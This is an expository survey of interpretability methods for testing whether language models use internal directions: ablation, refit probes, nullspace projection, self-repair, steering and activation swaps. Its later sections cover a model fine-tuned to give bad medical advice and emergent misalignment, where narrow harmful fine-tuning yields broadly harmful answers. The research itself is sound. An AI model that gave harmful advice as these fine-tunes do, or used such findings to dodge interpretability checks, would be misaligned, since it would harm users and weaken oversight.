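*Refit the Probe* illustrates the problem with a two-entry activation h = (y, y), where y is either 0 or 1. A probe that reads the first entry predicts y perfectly. Its direction is (1, 0), and ablating that direction gives h' = (0, y). The original probe now fails, but a new probe trained on the ablated activations predicts y just as well from the second entry.

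Ablating the first entry destroys the behaviour if the later layers read only that entry, but has no effect if they read only the second. The ablated activation contains the same information in both cases, so the result shows which copy the model reads, not whether it needs y. Later layers might also combine the copies. If they add the two entries, ablating one halves the signal, and the behaviour survives if half is enough. If they respond whenever either entry is 1, ablating one has no effect, and only ablating both shows that the model needs y.

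The concept survives in this example because the probe direction covers only one copy. Difference in means would give the direction (1, 1), scaled to length 1, and ablating that turns (y, y) into (0, 0). More generally, once a difference-in-means ablation makes the two class averages equal, a logistic regression trained on the same activations does best by ignoring them. Leftover linear copies at the same layer are therefore mainly a problem for probe directions. A difference-in-means ablation can still leave the concept in a nonlinear form or at other token positions, and later layers can recompute it.

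### What a new probe finds

Training a new probe on ablated activations is known as a refit check. In *Refit the Probe*, Yuhang Jiang ran it on small networks trained on three tasks:

- **Parity.** The network reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports at each position whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.
- **S3.** Each symbol stands for one of two ways of rearranging three objects, and the network reports the combined rearrangement so far, out of six possibilities.
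- **Dyck.** The network reads a sequence of brackets and reports how deeply nested the current position is, from 0 to 10.

Jiang used five architectures: a transformer, two versions of Mamba (a more recent design that updates a running state as it reads), and two older recurrent networks, the LSTM and the GRU. Each network had four layers and activations with 128 entries. Using four random seeds for each combination of task and architecture gave 60 networks.

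For the Dyck transformer, probe accuracy at the first layer was 1.000 before ablation and 1.000 after refitting. For Mamba on Parity, accuracy at the last layer went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of the 60 networks, the refitted probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy. The two exceptions were both Mamba networks trained on Parity, and only one of them lost much accuracy. A probe for more than two classes has several directions, and the information survived even when Jiang removed all of them.

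The effect on behaviour varied by task. Ablating the probe direction reduced the Dyck transformer's task accuracy by close to a third, although a new probe could still decode the nesting depth perfectly. On Parity and S3, the losses were between 0 and 4.9%. These small losses warrant some caution, because an appendix reports Parity losses of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer under what appears to be the same ablation, and does not explain the difference.

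A null result can also come from ablating a direction along which the activations barely vary. This can happen with a probe trained on standardised activations, because converting its weights back to the original scale gives more weight to entries with small standard deviations. Jiang therefore compared the variance along each probe direction with that along random directions, and did not interpret a single-direction ablation if the ratio was below three. For a pretrained Mamba model fine-tuned on Parity, the ratio averaged 1.0. Ablating the probe direction reduced the model's accuracy by 0.02%, but ablating a random direction would have been about as informative.

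Whether a behaviour survives ablation also depends on the layer. In the pretrained Mamba model fine-tuned on Dyck, the probe was most accurate at the last of 24 layers (99.0%). Ablating its direction there removed only 0.7% of the model's accuracy above chance, while the same procedure four layers earlier removed 46%. Testing only the last layer would therefore have given a null result.

### Erasing until no linear probe succeeds

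If one direction is not enough, a researcher can keep removing directions until a linear probe finds nothing. The procedure, iterative nullspace projection, comes from work by Ravfogel and colleagues in 2020:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Project the probe's direction out of every activation.
3. Train a new probe on what remains.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than chance, or until a preset limit on the number of directions.

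In 2021, Elazar and colleagues turned this into a test of use called amnesic probing. They erased the information from the model and measured the change in its behaviour. In the two-entry example, the first round removes (1, 0) and the second removes (0, 1), which leaves nothing for the third probe to detect. A model that depends on y at that layer must then fail, whichever copy it used.

Jiang's version adds a matched random control, which deletes the same number of random directions. The control matters because the procedure can remove most of a layer. To compare tasks with different chance levels, Jiang divided the loss in accuracy by the original accuracy above chance. For example, a Parity network that falls from 100% to 60% has lost 40 of the 50 points it had above chance, a relative loss of 0.8.

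On Parity and S3, the relative loss was between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture. For random subspaces of the same size, it was between 0.000 and 0.039. The table shows selected results, averaged over four seeds. The limit was 100 directions.

| Task and network | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Relative loss | Loss with random directions |
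|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.517 (0.500) | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 0.512 (0.500) | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 0.859 (0.500) | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| S3, transformer | 96 | 0.194 (0.167) | 0.968 | 0.039 |
| Dyck, transformer | 100 | 0.314 (0.091) | 0.932 | 0.586 |

Jiang concludes that the small effects of single-direction ablation came from the method, and that the networks did rely on these representations. That seems right, but the large losses from erasing the whole subspace are less surprising than they look. In eight of the ten Parity and S3 combinations, the erasure took place at the last layer for every seed, and the probe's target was the label the network had to output. Removing a network's answer just before it is output should ruin its performance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the procedure works than that the networks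 use some intermediate concept. It does show how misleading a null result from ablating one direction can be, since networks that were hardly affected by that ablation lost nearly all their performance when the whole subspace was erased.

The Parity result for Mamba varies widely between seeds (0.46 ± 0.40). In one network, erasing only 23 directions reduced a new probe's score to 0.514, yet the network's accuracy did not fall. This is the only network in the small-scale experiments where the erasure succeeded by the linear standard and the behaviour survived completely. The paper does not explain the case. A nonlinear trace of the answer might have survived, although little computation remains after the last layer that could use it.

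On Dyck, the procedure reached its limit of 100 deleted directions for every architecture. Deleting even 100 random directions out of 128 is very damaging, so Jiang compared the results at 32 directions instead. With 32 deleted, the transformer lost 0.83 and the two Mamba versions lost 0.56 and 0.67, while all three lost less than 0.04 when the directions were random. The LSTM and GRU results were harder to interpret because those networks lost 0.28 and 0.14 even with random directions.

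Jiang also ran the test on two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, after fine-tuning them on the tasks. Removing up to 256 of their 768 dimensions on Parity produced relative losses of 0.71 ± 0.35 for Pythia and 0.89 ± 0.19 for Mamba, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 for random subspaces. This is the same Mamba model whose single probe direction carried no more variance than a random one. However, most of the erasures were partial, since only 4 of the 16 pretrained runs across Parity and Dyck reached chance before the 256-dimension limit. Even a complete erasure would have removed only what linear probes can read. Ravfogel and colleagues later found that blocking one kind of nonlinear probe did not protect against another.

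### What a large drop still shows

*Refit the Probe* argues that if a new probe recovers the concept after ablation, even a large drop in accuracy cannot establish that the model needed it. This is a stronger claim than that null results are unreliable. Whether it is true depends on whether the thing needed is the concept or the ablated direction.

In the version of the two-entry example where later layers read only the first copy, ablating (1, 0) destroys the behaviour, but a new probe can still read y from the second entry. This is a case of causal use, because the model depended on the first entry, which carried y in normal operation. The second copy doesn't count against that, because the model was not reading it. The result doesn't show that destroying the behaviour requires removing all information about y, or that a model with different later layers could not have used the second copy.

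In the Parity LSTM, a new probe still predicted parity with 86% accuracy after 100 directions were removed, yet the network had lost 0.965 of its performance above chance. Removing random subspaces of the same size did not reduce performance. The network must have depended on something in the deleted subspace, but parity was still largely readable, so the result does not show what happens when the information is gone. By the paper's own standard, this case should not count as a completed necessity test. The same reservation applies in varying degrees to the seven of the ten Parity and S3 combinations that hit the limit.

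With a suitable random control, there are four possible outcomes:

| Behaviour after ablation | New probe at the same layer | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Still reads the concept | The model depended on the deleted direction or subspace; what remains does not replace it |
| Falls | At chance | The model depended on the deleted subspace, and no linearly readable copy remains at that layer |
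| Unchanged | Still reads the concept | Very little, since the model may be using what remains |
| Unchanged | At chance | The behaviour does not need a linearly readable copy at that layer |

The results in the first two rows still depend on the other premises of a self-ablation test. The last row is the strongest kind of null result, but it applies only to one layer and to linear probes. A refit check at that layer also cannot detect what happens in later layers.

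### Compensation by later components

Later parts of a network can change what they contribute when a researcher ablates an earlier part. Researchers call this self-repair. It happens within a single run, with the weights fixed, so it differs from a behaviour returning when training continues after an edit to the weights.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how later layers compensate for ablation in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family as it completed factual statements, such as which sport a person plays. They compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the logit (the raw score a model turns into a probability) of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit falls when a researcher ablates the layer and lets later layers respond. If later layers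 depended on the ablated one, the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, but for most layers it was smaller.

When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer often raised the answer's logit more than before. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest at the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. An ablation there that directly removed 1.0 from the answer's logit would therefore lower it by only about 0.3 overall.

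An earlier hypothesis was that models had learned to cope with missing parts through dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. But the study ablated whole layers and left open whether the same thing happens when individual features are ablated.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the difference between the actual change in the correct token's logit and the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the repair is 0.3. Repair was common in later layers but usually incomplete. It also varied widely between tokens, and sometimes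 the model did better after the ablation.

Perhaps 30% of the repair came from normalisation, which isn't a learned backup at all. Before producing its output, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges everything else in it. Directional ablation has the same effect at the point where it acts, because

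|h'|² = |h|² − (h·d)²

and the ablated activation can never be longer than the original. If the direction accounts for 10% of the squared length, a normalisation that immediately follows enlarges the remaining components by about 5%. If those components also favour the behaviour, they offset part of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that one explanation covers much of it. They say the components that appear to compensate were already working against the ablated component, and ablation only reduces what they were opposing.

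Ahmad and colleagues tested this on models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, which had to judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They took pairs of statements that differed only in the fact asserted, such as a true one and a matching false one, and gradually moved each core neuron's activation from its value on one statement toward its value on the other, rather than simply deleting the neuron. They described each setting by a dose λ, which is 1 at the original value, 0 halfway, and −1 at the other statement's value.

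They then measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the correct verdict at different doses. For 68 of them, a straight line with a reliable slope described the contribution:

E(λ) = own + γλ

A component with a negative γ is a counterweight. For example, if own is 0.5 and γ is −1.5, the component lowers the verdict's margin by 1.0 in the normal run (λ = 1) and raises it by 0.5 halfway through the swap (λ = 0). The component follows the same rule throughout, although it would look like a backup that had switched on. Of the 68 components, 52 were counterweights, and the other 16 reinforced the core neurons' signal.

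The straight line is the main evidence against a reserve component that switches on, which should do nothing until the signal falls below some level. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues note that this shows a smooth response but doesn't rule out other smooth curves. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, but swapping an activation for its opposite may not shrink the residual stream the way deleting it does. The evidence also comes mainly from one task and one output token, and from components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so it supports their account for that setting more than for self-repair in general.

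Their dose scale also makes zero ablation easier to interpret. In the earlier refusal example, the halfway point between the averages for ordinary requests (3) and harmful ones (8) is 5.5. For a harmful request, 8 corresponds to a dose of 1, 3 to a dose of −1, and zero to a dose of −2.2. Zero ablation goes well past the ordinary value and could provoke a larger compensating response than removing the difference between the two kinds of request would. For an ordinary request, the same ablation is a dose of +2.2, which exaggerates the request's difference from a harmful one.

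Whichever account of self-repair is right, ablation may change behaviour only slightly because a large gain elsewhere offsets most of a large direct loss. A researcher can measure the direct effect alone by holding later components at their outputs from the unablated run.

### Backup causes

Philosophers of causation have long dealt with the same difficulty. On the counterfactual view associated with David Lewis, an event depends on a cause if it happens when the cause happens and would not have happened without it. Researchers apply this test to a network when they ablate part of it. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that interpretability has inherited the test's known problems.

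The standard example of what philosophers call overdetermination is two children, Suzy and Billy, throwing rocks at a bottle. Their rocks hit it at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, and also without Billy's, so the test implies that neither throw caused the break. This corresponds to the version of the two-entry example where later layers respond if either entry is 1.

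In an example of preemption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's throw is clearly the cause, even though the bottle would still have broken without it. Mueller classifies both the Hydra effect and the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 as preemption. These backup heads become more active when a researcher ablates the heads that normally supply the answer.

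Mueller writes that ablating one component at a time would find the first cause and miss the backup. But a perfect backup would leave the output unchanged, so a researcher who measured only the output, and not changes inside the network, would miss both. Self-repair in language models is usually partial, so ablation still finds many components that have backups.

If Ahmad and colleagues are right, the analogy needs some adjustment, because Billy's rock is a backup cause that does nothing to the bottle if Suzy's hits first, whereas a counterweight is active in the normal run and works against the outcome. In both cases, though, ablating a component changes the outcome by less than the component was contributing.

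Hidden causes may not explain every null result. Mueller points out that when several parts of a network support the same output, their effects often add up, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect. When he wrote, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although there was evidence of preemption. He was unsure how far the argument applies to methods that erase a concept by projection, but suggested that intervening at a single layer could still miss a backup in a later one.

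Testing every combination of components would reveal all such causes, but the number of combinations grows too quickly for this to be practical. Mueller recommends searching step by step for sets to ablate together, using more varied inputs, and activating components that are normally inactive. This last method tests sufficiency and is closer to steering than to ablation.

### Fifteen name features in GPT-2

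An experiment on the task where Wang and colleagues found backup heads shows that these explanations can be hard to tell apart. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", where the right continuation is the name that has appeared only once. Munigety measured the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name.

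Munigety looked for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of candidate features, only some of which are active at a time. The autoencoder was small, with 1,024 features, and was trained on 2,000 of these sentences, using only the layer 9 activations at the last token. Each of the 16 names in the data had at least one feature that was much more active when that name was the correct answer than when it was the distractor.

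Ablating one such feature lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67 on sentences whose answer was the feature's own name, and barely affected other sentences. Ablating the fifteen most selective features together lowered the average logit difference across all sentences from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still chose the right name in 98.4% of sentences. Munigety concludes that the features contribute to the answer but are not necessary for it, and that the network has redundant pathways.

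The first conclusion is well supported for these sentences, but the second does not follow from the accuracy figure alone. A logit difference of 3.71 means that the model gives the correct name about 41 times the probability of the other one, and at 3.33 the ratio is still about 28. The model could therefore lose some of the signal and still get the answer right, whether or not anything compensated.

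Ablating fifteen features was also less drastic than it sounds. The ten most selective features each belonged to a different name, and ablating one hardly affected sentences with other answers. Removing the features for Tom and Jane, for example, should make little difference to a sentence whose answer is Mary. For most sentences, the combined ablation was therefore closer to removing one relevant feature than to removing fifteen copies of the same information. Accuracy was already 98.4% after the first ablation and did not change as Munigety ablated more features.

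Much of the information about the name may also have been outside the ablated features. Together, the fifteen features explained only 31% of the variance in the activations, compared with 99.7% for the full autoencoder. Some of the remaining variance could be about the name, as in the two-entry example. The name also remains at its original position in the sentence, where attention heads in later layers can read it again. In Munigety's own tests, a head in layer 10 helped to supply the answer at the last token.

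How strongly a feature responded to a name was a poor guide to how much ablating it mattered. Among the ten features tested individually, the ratio of a feature's activity when its name was the answer to its activity in the other role had a correlation of −0.56 with the effect of ablation. The feature for "Sid" was over 300 times as active when Sid was the answer, but ablating it caused a drop of only 0.34 logits, while the feature for "Jane" had a ratio of 19 and ablating it caused a drop of 1.16. When Munigety reworded the sentences, the features still responded strongly, but the average effect of ablating them fell from 0.89 to 0.42. A null result on one set of prompts may therefore be due as much to the wording as to the feature.

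## Adding and swapping a feature as checks on removal

Because ablation can miss a feature that a model uses, researchers often pair it with two other interventions. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation, *h'* = *h* + α*d*, to test whether this can produce the behaviour. An interchange intervention, a form of activation patching, replaces the feature's value on one input with its value on another to test whether the output changes as expected for the new value of the concept.

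Suppose a direction represents grammatical number, and the model is about to choose a verb after "the keys". If the model uses the direction, ablating it should make the choice less reliable, and steering toward the singular should make "is" more likely. Swapping in the value from another subject tests the most specific prediction of the three, because the value from "the key" should make the model write "is" and the value from another plural subject should change nothing.

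### The case for adding instead of removing

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) chose steering because they thought ablation would understate what a feature does. They used sparse autoencoders to find features in Gemma-3-4B-IT that distinguish whether the model is answering as the default assistant, playing an assigned persona (such as a robot or a dog), or writing a story.

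There are two reasons to expect false negatives from ablation. An autoencoder often splits one underlying feature into several, so ablating one leaves the others in place. The model also attends to the same information at more than one token, so it can rebuild at one position what a researcher removed at another. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour associated with it. Adding a feature avoids both problems, because the extra signal reaches later layers even when other features or positions carry the same information.

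These reasons explain why a null result is weak evidence, but they don't show that the feature matters in normal operation. Danilov and colleagues give no figures for the preliminary check. If they found the link between feature and behaviour by steering, the failed ablations could also mean that the model seldom relies on those features. Ablating a group of related features together would help separate the two explanations.

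They also acknowledge that steering is off-distribution, meaning that it creates activations the model would not normally have. They steered by adding or subtracting twice the feature's peak activation at every token. Suppose the peak is 100 and the feature's activation at some token is 60. Ablating the feature subtracts 60 there and nothing where the feature is inactive, while negative steering subtracts 200 everywhere. Activations in this kind of autoencoder are never negative, so negative steering pushes the model toward a state the feature cannot represent. They therefore drew conclusions from the direction and consistency of an effect, not from how it varied with steering strength.

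Even random directions often changed the text consistently enough to pass the test applied to real features. Of 50 random directions per layer, steered at matched strengths, 72% passed at layer 9, 60% at layer 17 and 40% at layer 22. However, none of them made the model behave more like the default assistant, while 15 of the selected features did.

### Why steering success does not show normal use

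Steering shows how later layers respond to a large amount of a direction. The model normally uses the direction only if ordinary inputs also differ along it and those differences are large enough to affect the output.

The effect of adding a feature can be a poor guide to when that feature is normally active. Adding Danilov and colleagues' feature 17452 makes the model step out of a role or story and comment, as the assistant, on how to play the part or write the text. In their data, though, the feature was active on every request for a story and had essentially no activity in the other settings. It may help prepare the model to write a story, but the steering result alone might have suggested that it is active when the model speaks as the assistant.

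The evidence is stronger when a feature's natural activity and the effects of steering agree. Feature 4360 was active in 7.7% of assistant samples but in over 90% of persona samples and story requests. Adding it made the writing more immersed in the character, and subtracting it brought back the assistant's manner. Still, Danilov and colleagues caution against treating this feature, or a similar one, as necessary or sufficient for immersed writing.

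### Swapping a value between inputs

To swap a feature along a unit vector *d*, a researcher runs the model on a source input, records the activation *s*, and then changes the activation *h* on the target input to

h' = h + (s·d − h·d)d

In the earlier refusal example, replacing a harmful request's coordinate with an ordinary request's lowers it from about 8 to 3, much as affine ablation does. If the model uses the coordinate to determine whether to refuse, the reverse swap should make it more likely to refuse the ordinary request. Both values occur naturally, but the combination of a swapped value with the rest of the activation may not.

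Researchers often report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the output matches the prediction. Goyal, Daumé and colleagues use swaps in *Causal Differentiating Concepts* to define which concept distinguishes two classes of behaviour. Swapping that concept must turn one behaviour into the other for some inputs, and swapping any other single concept must never do so. They state this definition for an idealised model of the concepts. In a real network, a researcher could rule out only the other concepts they had thought to test.

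### Swaps that work through a dormant pathway

A swap can change the output exactly as predicted even when the model normally uses a different direction to produce that output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and demonstrate it with a tiny network. The network turns a number *x* into three hidden entries, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second entry plus the third. The output is always *x* and comes from the third entry, because the second, which could also affect the output, is always 0. The first entry varies with the input but has no effect on the output.

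The table shows the results when the input is 1 and the source input for swaps is 5. The diagonal direction is (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1.

| Intervention | Hidden entries | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Swap the first entry | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Swap the second entry | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Swap the first two entries in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Swap along the diagonal direction | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
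| Ablate the diagonal direction | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | 0 |

The diagonal swap makes the network behave as if its input were 5, even though the third entry is still 1. The swap takes the difference between the inputs from the first entry and writes half of it into the second, which is normally dormant.

Ablation has the same problem. Makelov and colleagues point out that their reasoning extends to setting a projection to zero. Deleting the diagonal direction makes the output 0 for every input, and replacing the coordinate along it with its mean also makes the output constant. Steering along the direction changes the output as well. A researcher could therefore remove, add and swap this direction, get the expected effect each time, and still be wrong about the route the signal takes.

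They found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the two-name sentences described in the previous section. The model uses information about the repeated name's position to choose the right name. Some attention heads write this information into the residual stream, and later heads read it. A feed-forward layer lies between them, but earlier work had found that it contributes little to the task.

Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that swapping along it produces the desired output. They trained one direction in the feed-forward layer and another in the residual stream. In the results below, a 100% fall means the model, on average, no longer prefers the correct name.

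| What they swapped | Fall in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part the output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Feed-forward layer, whole activation | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the main name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
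| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Removing a component that cannot influence the output by itself eliminated most of the feed-forward direction's effect. Swapping the whole layer slightly strengthened the correct answer. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the later heads' attention between the two names.

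Makelov and colleagues recommend working in the residual stream because every update at a token passes through it. Most of the ablations described so far act there, so this failure is less of a concern for them.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the geometry but dispute that it shows an illusion. The output of the small network can also be written as *x* − *x* + *x*, where the diagonal direction contributes *x*, the perpendicular direction (1, −1, 0) contributes −*x*, and the third entry contributes *x*. On this view, the swap identifies a real part of the computation whose effect another part normally cancels.

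They also argue that the test for illusions can reject good explanations. When they applied it to the third entry, which does carry the signal, removing the part that the output weights map to zero left only 20% of the effect. That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its shortened length. Rescaling it to length 1 preserves the full effect of both the third entry and the diagonal direction. The test therefore fails to distinguish the two in this network with or without rescaling, which supports the objection in the toy case.

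Wu and colleagues' objections to the GPT-2 evidence are less decisive. They treat a flip rate of 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure, since the model gets about 92% of these sentences right. They also note that a large percentage fall in the logit difference can be trivial if the model had little preference to begin with. But the original logit difference averaged about 3.5, so a fall of nearly half is substantial, and several components with effects of that size could together change the answer. Their case is stronger against a separate experiment on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair.

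The remaining disagreement is whether parts that always cancel belong in an explanation. Makelov and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely to be common. They also found effective directions even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. This is strong evidence against the claim that the model normally uses the feed-forward direction, because the direction's effect did not depend on anything the layer had learned.

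*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that swapping part of an activation can have a larger effect than swapping all of it under more general conditions. To a first approximation, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts add up to the effect of swapping the whole activation, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. In the small network, swapping the diagonal direction changes the output by +4, swapping the perpendicular direction changes it by −4, and swapping both leaves it unchanged.

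Training can favor such parts. On a sentiment task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction just before the output with an objective that rewards larger effects. Swapping it moved the output three times as far as replacing the entire input. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the objective, so that it targeted the effect of the full input. Researchers don't fit difference-in-means directions or probes to the effect of an intervention, so those methods don't reward larger effects. Swapping the whole activation is still a useful reference.

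### Moving an attention head's output to another prompt

Different kinds of evidence can point to the same component but support different claims about it. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) ran four tests on attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The prompts asked for arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates or clock times.

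1. For necessity, Quirke zeroed a head at every token and measured how much less likely the correct answer became, relative to the damage on other kinds of question.
2. For decodability, a simple classifier had to read the kind of question or operation from the head's output.
3. For same-prompt repair, Quirke zeroed the head and then restored its original output at only the prompt tokens or only the answer tokens.
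4. For cross-prompt transfer, Quirke copied the head's output from a prompt that asked for one operation into a matched prompt that asked for another.

"Transfer" here means transfer between two prompts in the same model. Restoring a head everywhere would necessarily undo the ablation, so the third test mainly shows when the model needs the head.

The fourth test needs controls because copying an activation can transfer much more than the operation. A same-answer control copies from a prompt with the same answer but a different operation, to check whether the copy just promotes a particular answer. A same-computation control keeps the operation and changes the surrounding context. Quirke also used random changes of matched size, and copied a prompt's own activations back into it, which should have no effect.

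In Qwen, zeroing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer to clock-time questions by 1.875, against at most 0.486 for other kinds of question. For the leading head, restoring its output at prompt tokens repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then copied that head's output from prompts that asked for a time some hours later into prompts that asked for an earlier time. The log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.209, which would fit the head carrying an instruction to add. But it rose by 1.338 when the source prompt asked for the same operation as the target, so the copy was moving general context rather than addition.

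In Quirke's main results, eight heads or sets of heads passed the first two tests, and prompt-token restoration largely repaired the damage. None of the eight passed the fourth test. In five cases, the copied output had almost no effect or moved the answer in the wrong direction. In the other three, the controls moved the answer about as much as the copied output did.

The positive controls limit what we can conclude from these failures. They showed that the method can detect an operation that can be transferred between prompts, but none showed that it would work for attention heads in the larger models. In Qwen, adding a known task vector to prompts that left the task unspecified raised success on comparisons from 27% to 80%, but the same vector never overrode an explicit instruction to do the opposite. Quirke also trained a small transformer on addition and subtraction three times. One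 of the three versions formed a compact representation of the operation, and adding a mean-difference vector to that version raised successful overrides from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the best random control.

Transfer also failed in an extension to two-step arithmetic in Qwen, where adding a direction that separated addition from subtraction produced the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials each way. Quirke tried to repeat this in Llama, but the setup failed before the intervention, so that test provides no evidence for or against transfer.

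The results support the study's main finding, that the four properties do not always occur together, although the full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, with 25 questions per type. The results do not rule out that the models use these heads, because a target prompt still contains the word "before", and other heads may keep supplying the operation it calls for. Cross-prompt transfer tests whether a component carries an instruction that also works in other prompts, which is a stronger claim than that the model causally uses the component.

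### Swapping between a fine-tuned model and its base

Researchers can also run two models on the same prompt and copy activations from one to the other. This makes most sense when one is a fine-tuned version of the other, because their activation spaces are then likely to have similar coordinates. Since the prompt stays fixed, the swap tests which differences introduced by fine-tuning affect the behaviour.

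An exploratory experiment in 2026 tested swapping on a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. The fine-tuning added a small set of weights and left the original ones unchanged. Copying the outputs of 17 attention heads from the base model into the fine-tuned one raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 27 out of 36, close to the base model's 30. Ablating a single difference-in-means direction raised it only to 10. A similar swap in a Llama model raised safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30. The experiment used one random seed and a language model as judge, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

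Swapping those heads' outputs is enough to restore most of the safe behaviour, but it doesn't show which concept they carry, because copying enough of the base model into its fine-tuned version will make the two behave alike.

Adding the single direction to the base model shifted its multiple-choice score almost as far as adopting the bad advice would have, and much further than adding a random direction did. This result was misleading, because in written answers to 15 questions, unsafe answers rose only from 0 to 2, compared with 1 for the random direction. Removing the direction from the fine-tuned model had increased safe answers from 1 to 6 out of 15. The direction seems to contribute to the behaviour without being able to produce it by itself.

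### Combining the three interventions

Researchers usually test removal and addition together. If both change the behaviour in the expected way, and by more than suitable controls do, the direction has a causal effect on the behaviour. But the diagonal direction in the small network would pass both tests, so passing them does not establish that the signal normally passes through that direction.

Swapping a direction's value between ordinary inputs strengthens the case that the model uses the concept if the output changes to the specific value the concept predicts, and does not change in same-answer and same-context controls. If the direction is inside one component, swapping the whole component should also have a clear, similar effect. In the residual stream, a whole swap replaces everything at that token, so it is mainly useful for checking whether the direction's effect is implausibly large.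 A researcher working there also needs evidence that later components read the direction, as Makelov and colleagues had for name position. Removal, a controlled swap and evidence of how the direction affects the output together support a claim of causal use, even if adding the direction alone cannot produce the behaviour.

If removal has no effect but addition does, the model may have redundant copies of the feature, or it may respond to the direction without normally using it. A swap can sometimes distinguish these two cases. In the earlier example, later layers respond if either of two entries is 1. Ablating one entry changes nothing, but swapping a 1 into either entry when both are 0 turns the behaviour on.

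## Removing a direction during training, at run time and from the weights

The ablations described so far mostly act on a trained model while it runs. Researchers also describe a direction as "removed" when they block it during training or edit it out of the weights. Ablating at run time tests whether a trained model needs the direction to show a behaviour, while ablating during training tests whether the model needs it to learn the behaviour. Editing the weights changes only what the edited matrices contribute, and may leave the direction in the activations.

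In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (July 2026), Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf applied all of these interventions to one subspace. Nadaf was studying emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice using LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. A second language model graded the answers from 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

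### A subspace fixed before fine-tuning

To avoid the circularity of building a direction from a model's own misbehaviour, Nadaf extracted the subspace from the original model and saved it before training any of the fine-tunes in the experiment. The extraction had three steps:

1. The model wrote a response to a user's question under a neutral system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation).
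2. The model read that response twice. One system prompt described the writer as someone who gives "dangerously reckless and harmful guidance", and the other described a careful and helpful writer.
3. Nadaf averaged the activations over the response tokens in each reading and subtracted the careful average from the reckless one.

The response was identical in both readings, so its wording, topic or length cannot explain the difference. Nadaf repeated this with 12 questions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code) and kept up to four main directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. In a version that pooled many layers, the subspaces from different domains overlapped by an average of 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

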